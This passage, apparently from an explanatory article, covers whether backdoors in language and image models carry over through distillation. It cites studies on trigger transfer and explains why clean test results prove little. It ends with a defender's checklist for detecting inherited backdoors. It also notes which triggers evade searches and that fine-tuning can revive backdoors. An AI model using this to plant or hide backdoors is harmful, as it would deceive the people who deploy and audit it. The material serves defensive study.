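Distilling several times with different random seeds shows how stable the result is. For the Llama teachers whose trigger appeared at random positions, Sumit and colleagues found that selectivity fell by an average of 42 points from teacher to student, with a standard deviation of 31 points across three seeds. The exact formula behind the rule of three also applies to seeds. If three students out of three are clean, the procedure could still produce a backdoored student up to 63% of the time. If ten out of ten are clean, that limit falls to 26%. A defender should therefore test the student they intend to use, rather than rely on tests of others made the same way.

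A clean result with one transfer set doesn't show that a student distilled on another will be clean. Hong and colleagues' BadNets grid did not transfer through clean CIFAR-10 images but transferred almost intact through generated images and patches. Clean-looking students from several sets don't prove that the teacher is safe either, because they may all contain a similar backdoor. Liu and colleagues' contrast backdoor survived changes to the student's architecture, dataset and task.

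A low ASR shows that the student ignores the tested trigger in the positions and forms the researcher tried. A failed trigger search shows only that this search found no unusually small pattern, which is little evidence against triggers such as warped images, high contrast or a combination of common words. Neither result covers the student after later fine-tuning, which could bring back a backdoor that the weights still contain.

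### A checklist

1. Trace the starting weights to their source and run the per-class search on them before distilling. This tests whether the student starts with the backdoor.
2. Trace the transfer data to its source, count the teacher's top answers by class, and inspect the inputs in any class that comes up too often. This tests whether transfer inputs activate the teacher's trigger response.
3. Distill another student on unrelated transfer data with a new seed, and run the search on both students. A pattern that works on only one suggests that the teacher's outputs on that student's data carried a trace of the trigger rule.
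4. Train a reference student from a trusted teacher on the same inputs, or on labels alone, and run the same search with the same size limits. This tests whether students respond to the pattern without inheriting anything.
5. If the trigger is known, measure the ASR of the student and its references on at least 3,000 triggered inputs from outside the target class. This tests all four conditions together, for that trigger.
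6. After release, count the disagreements between teacher and student by class and inspect any excess. This tests all four conditions on the inputs the student actually receives, except where both models give the attacker's answer.
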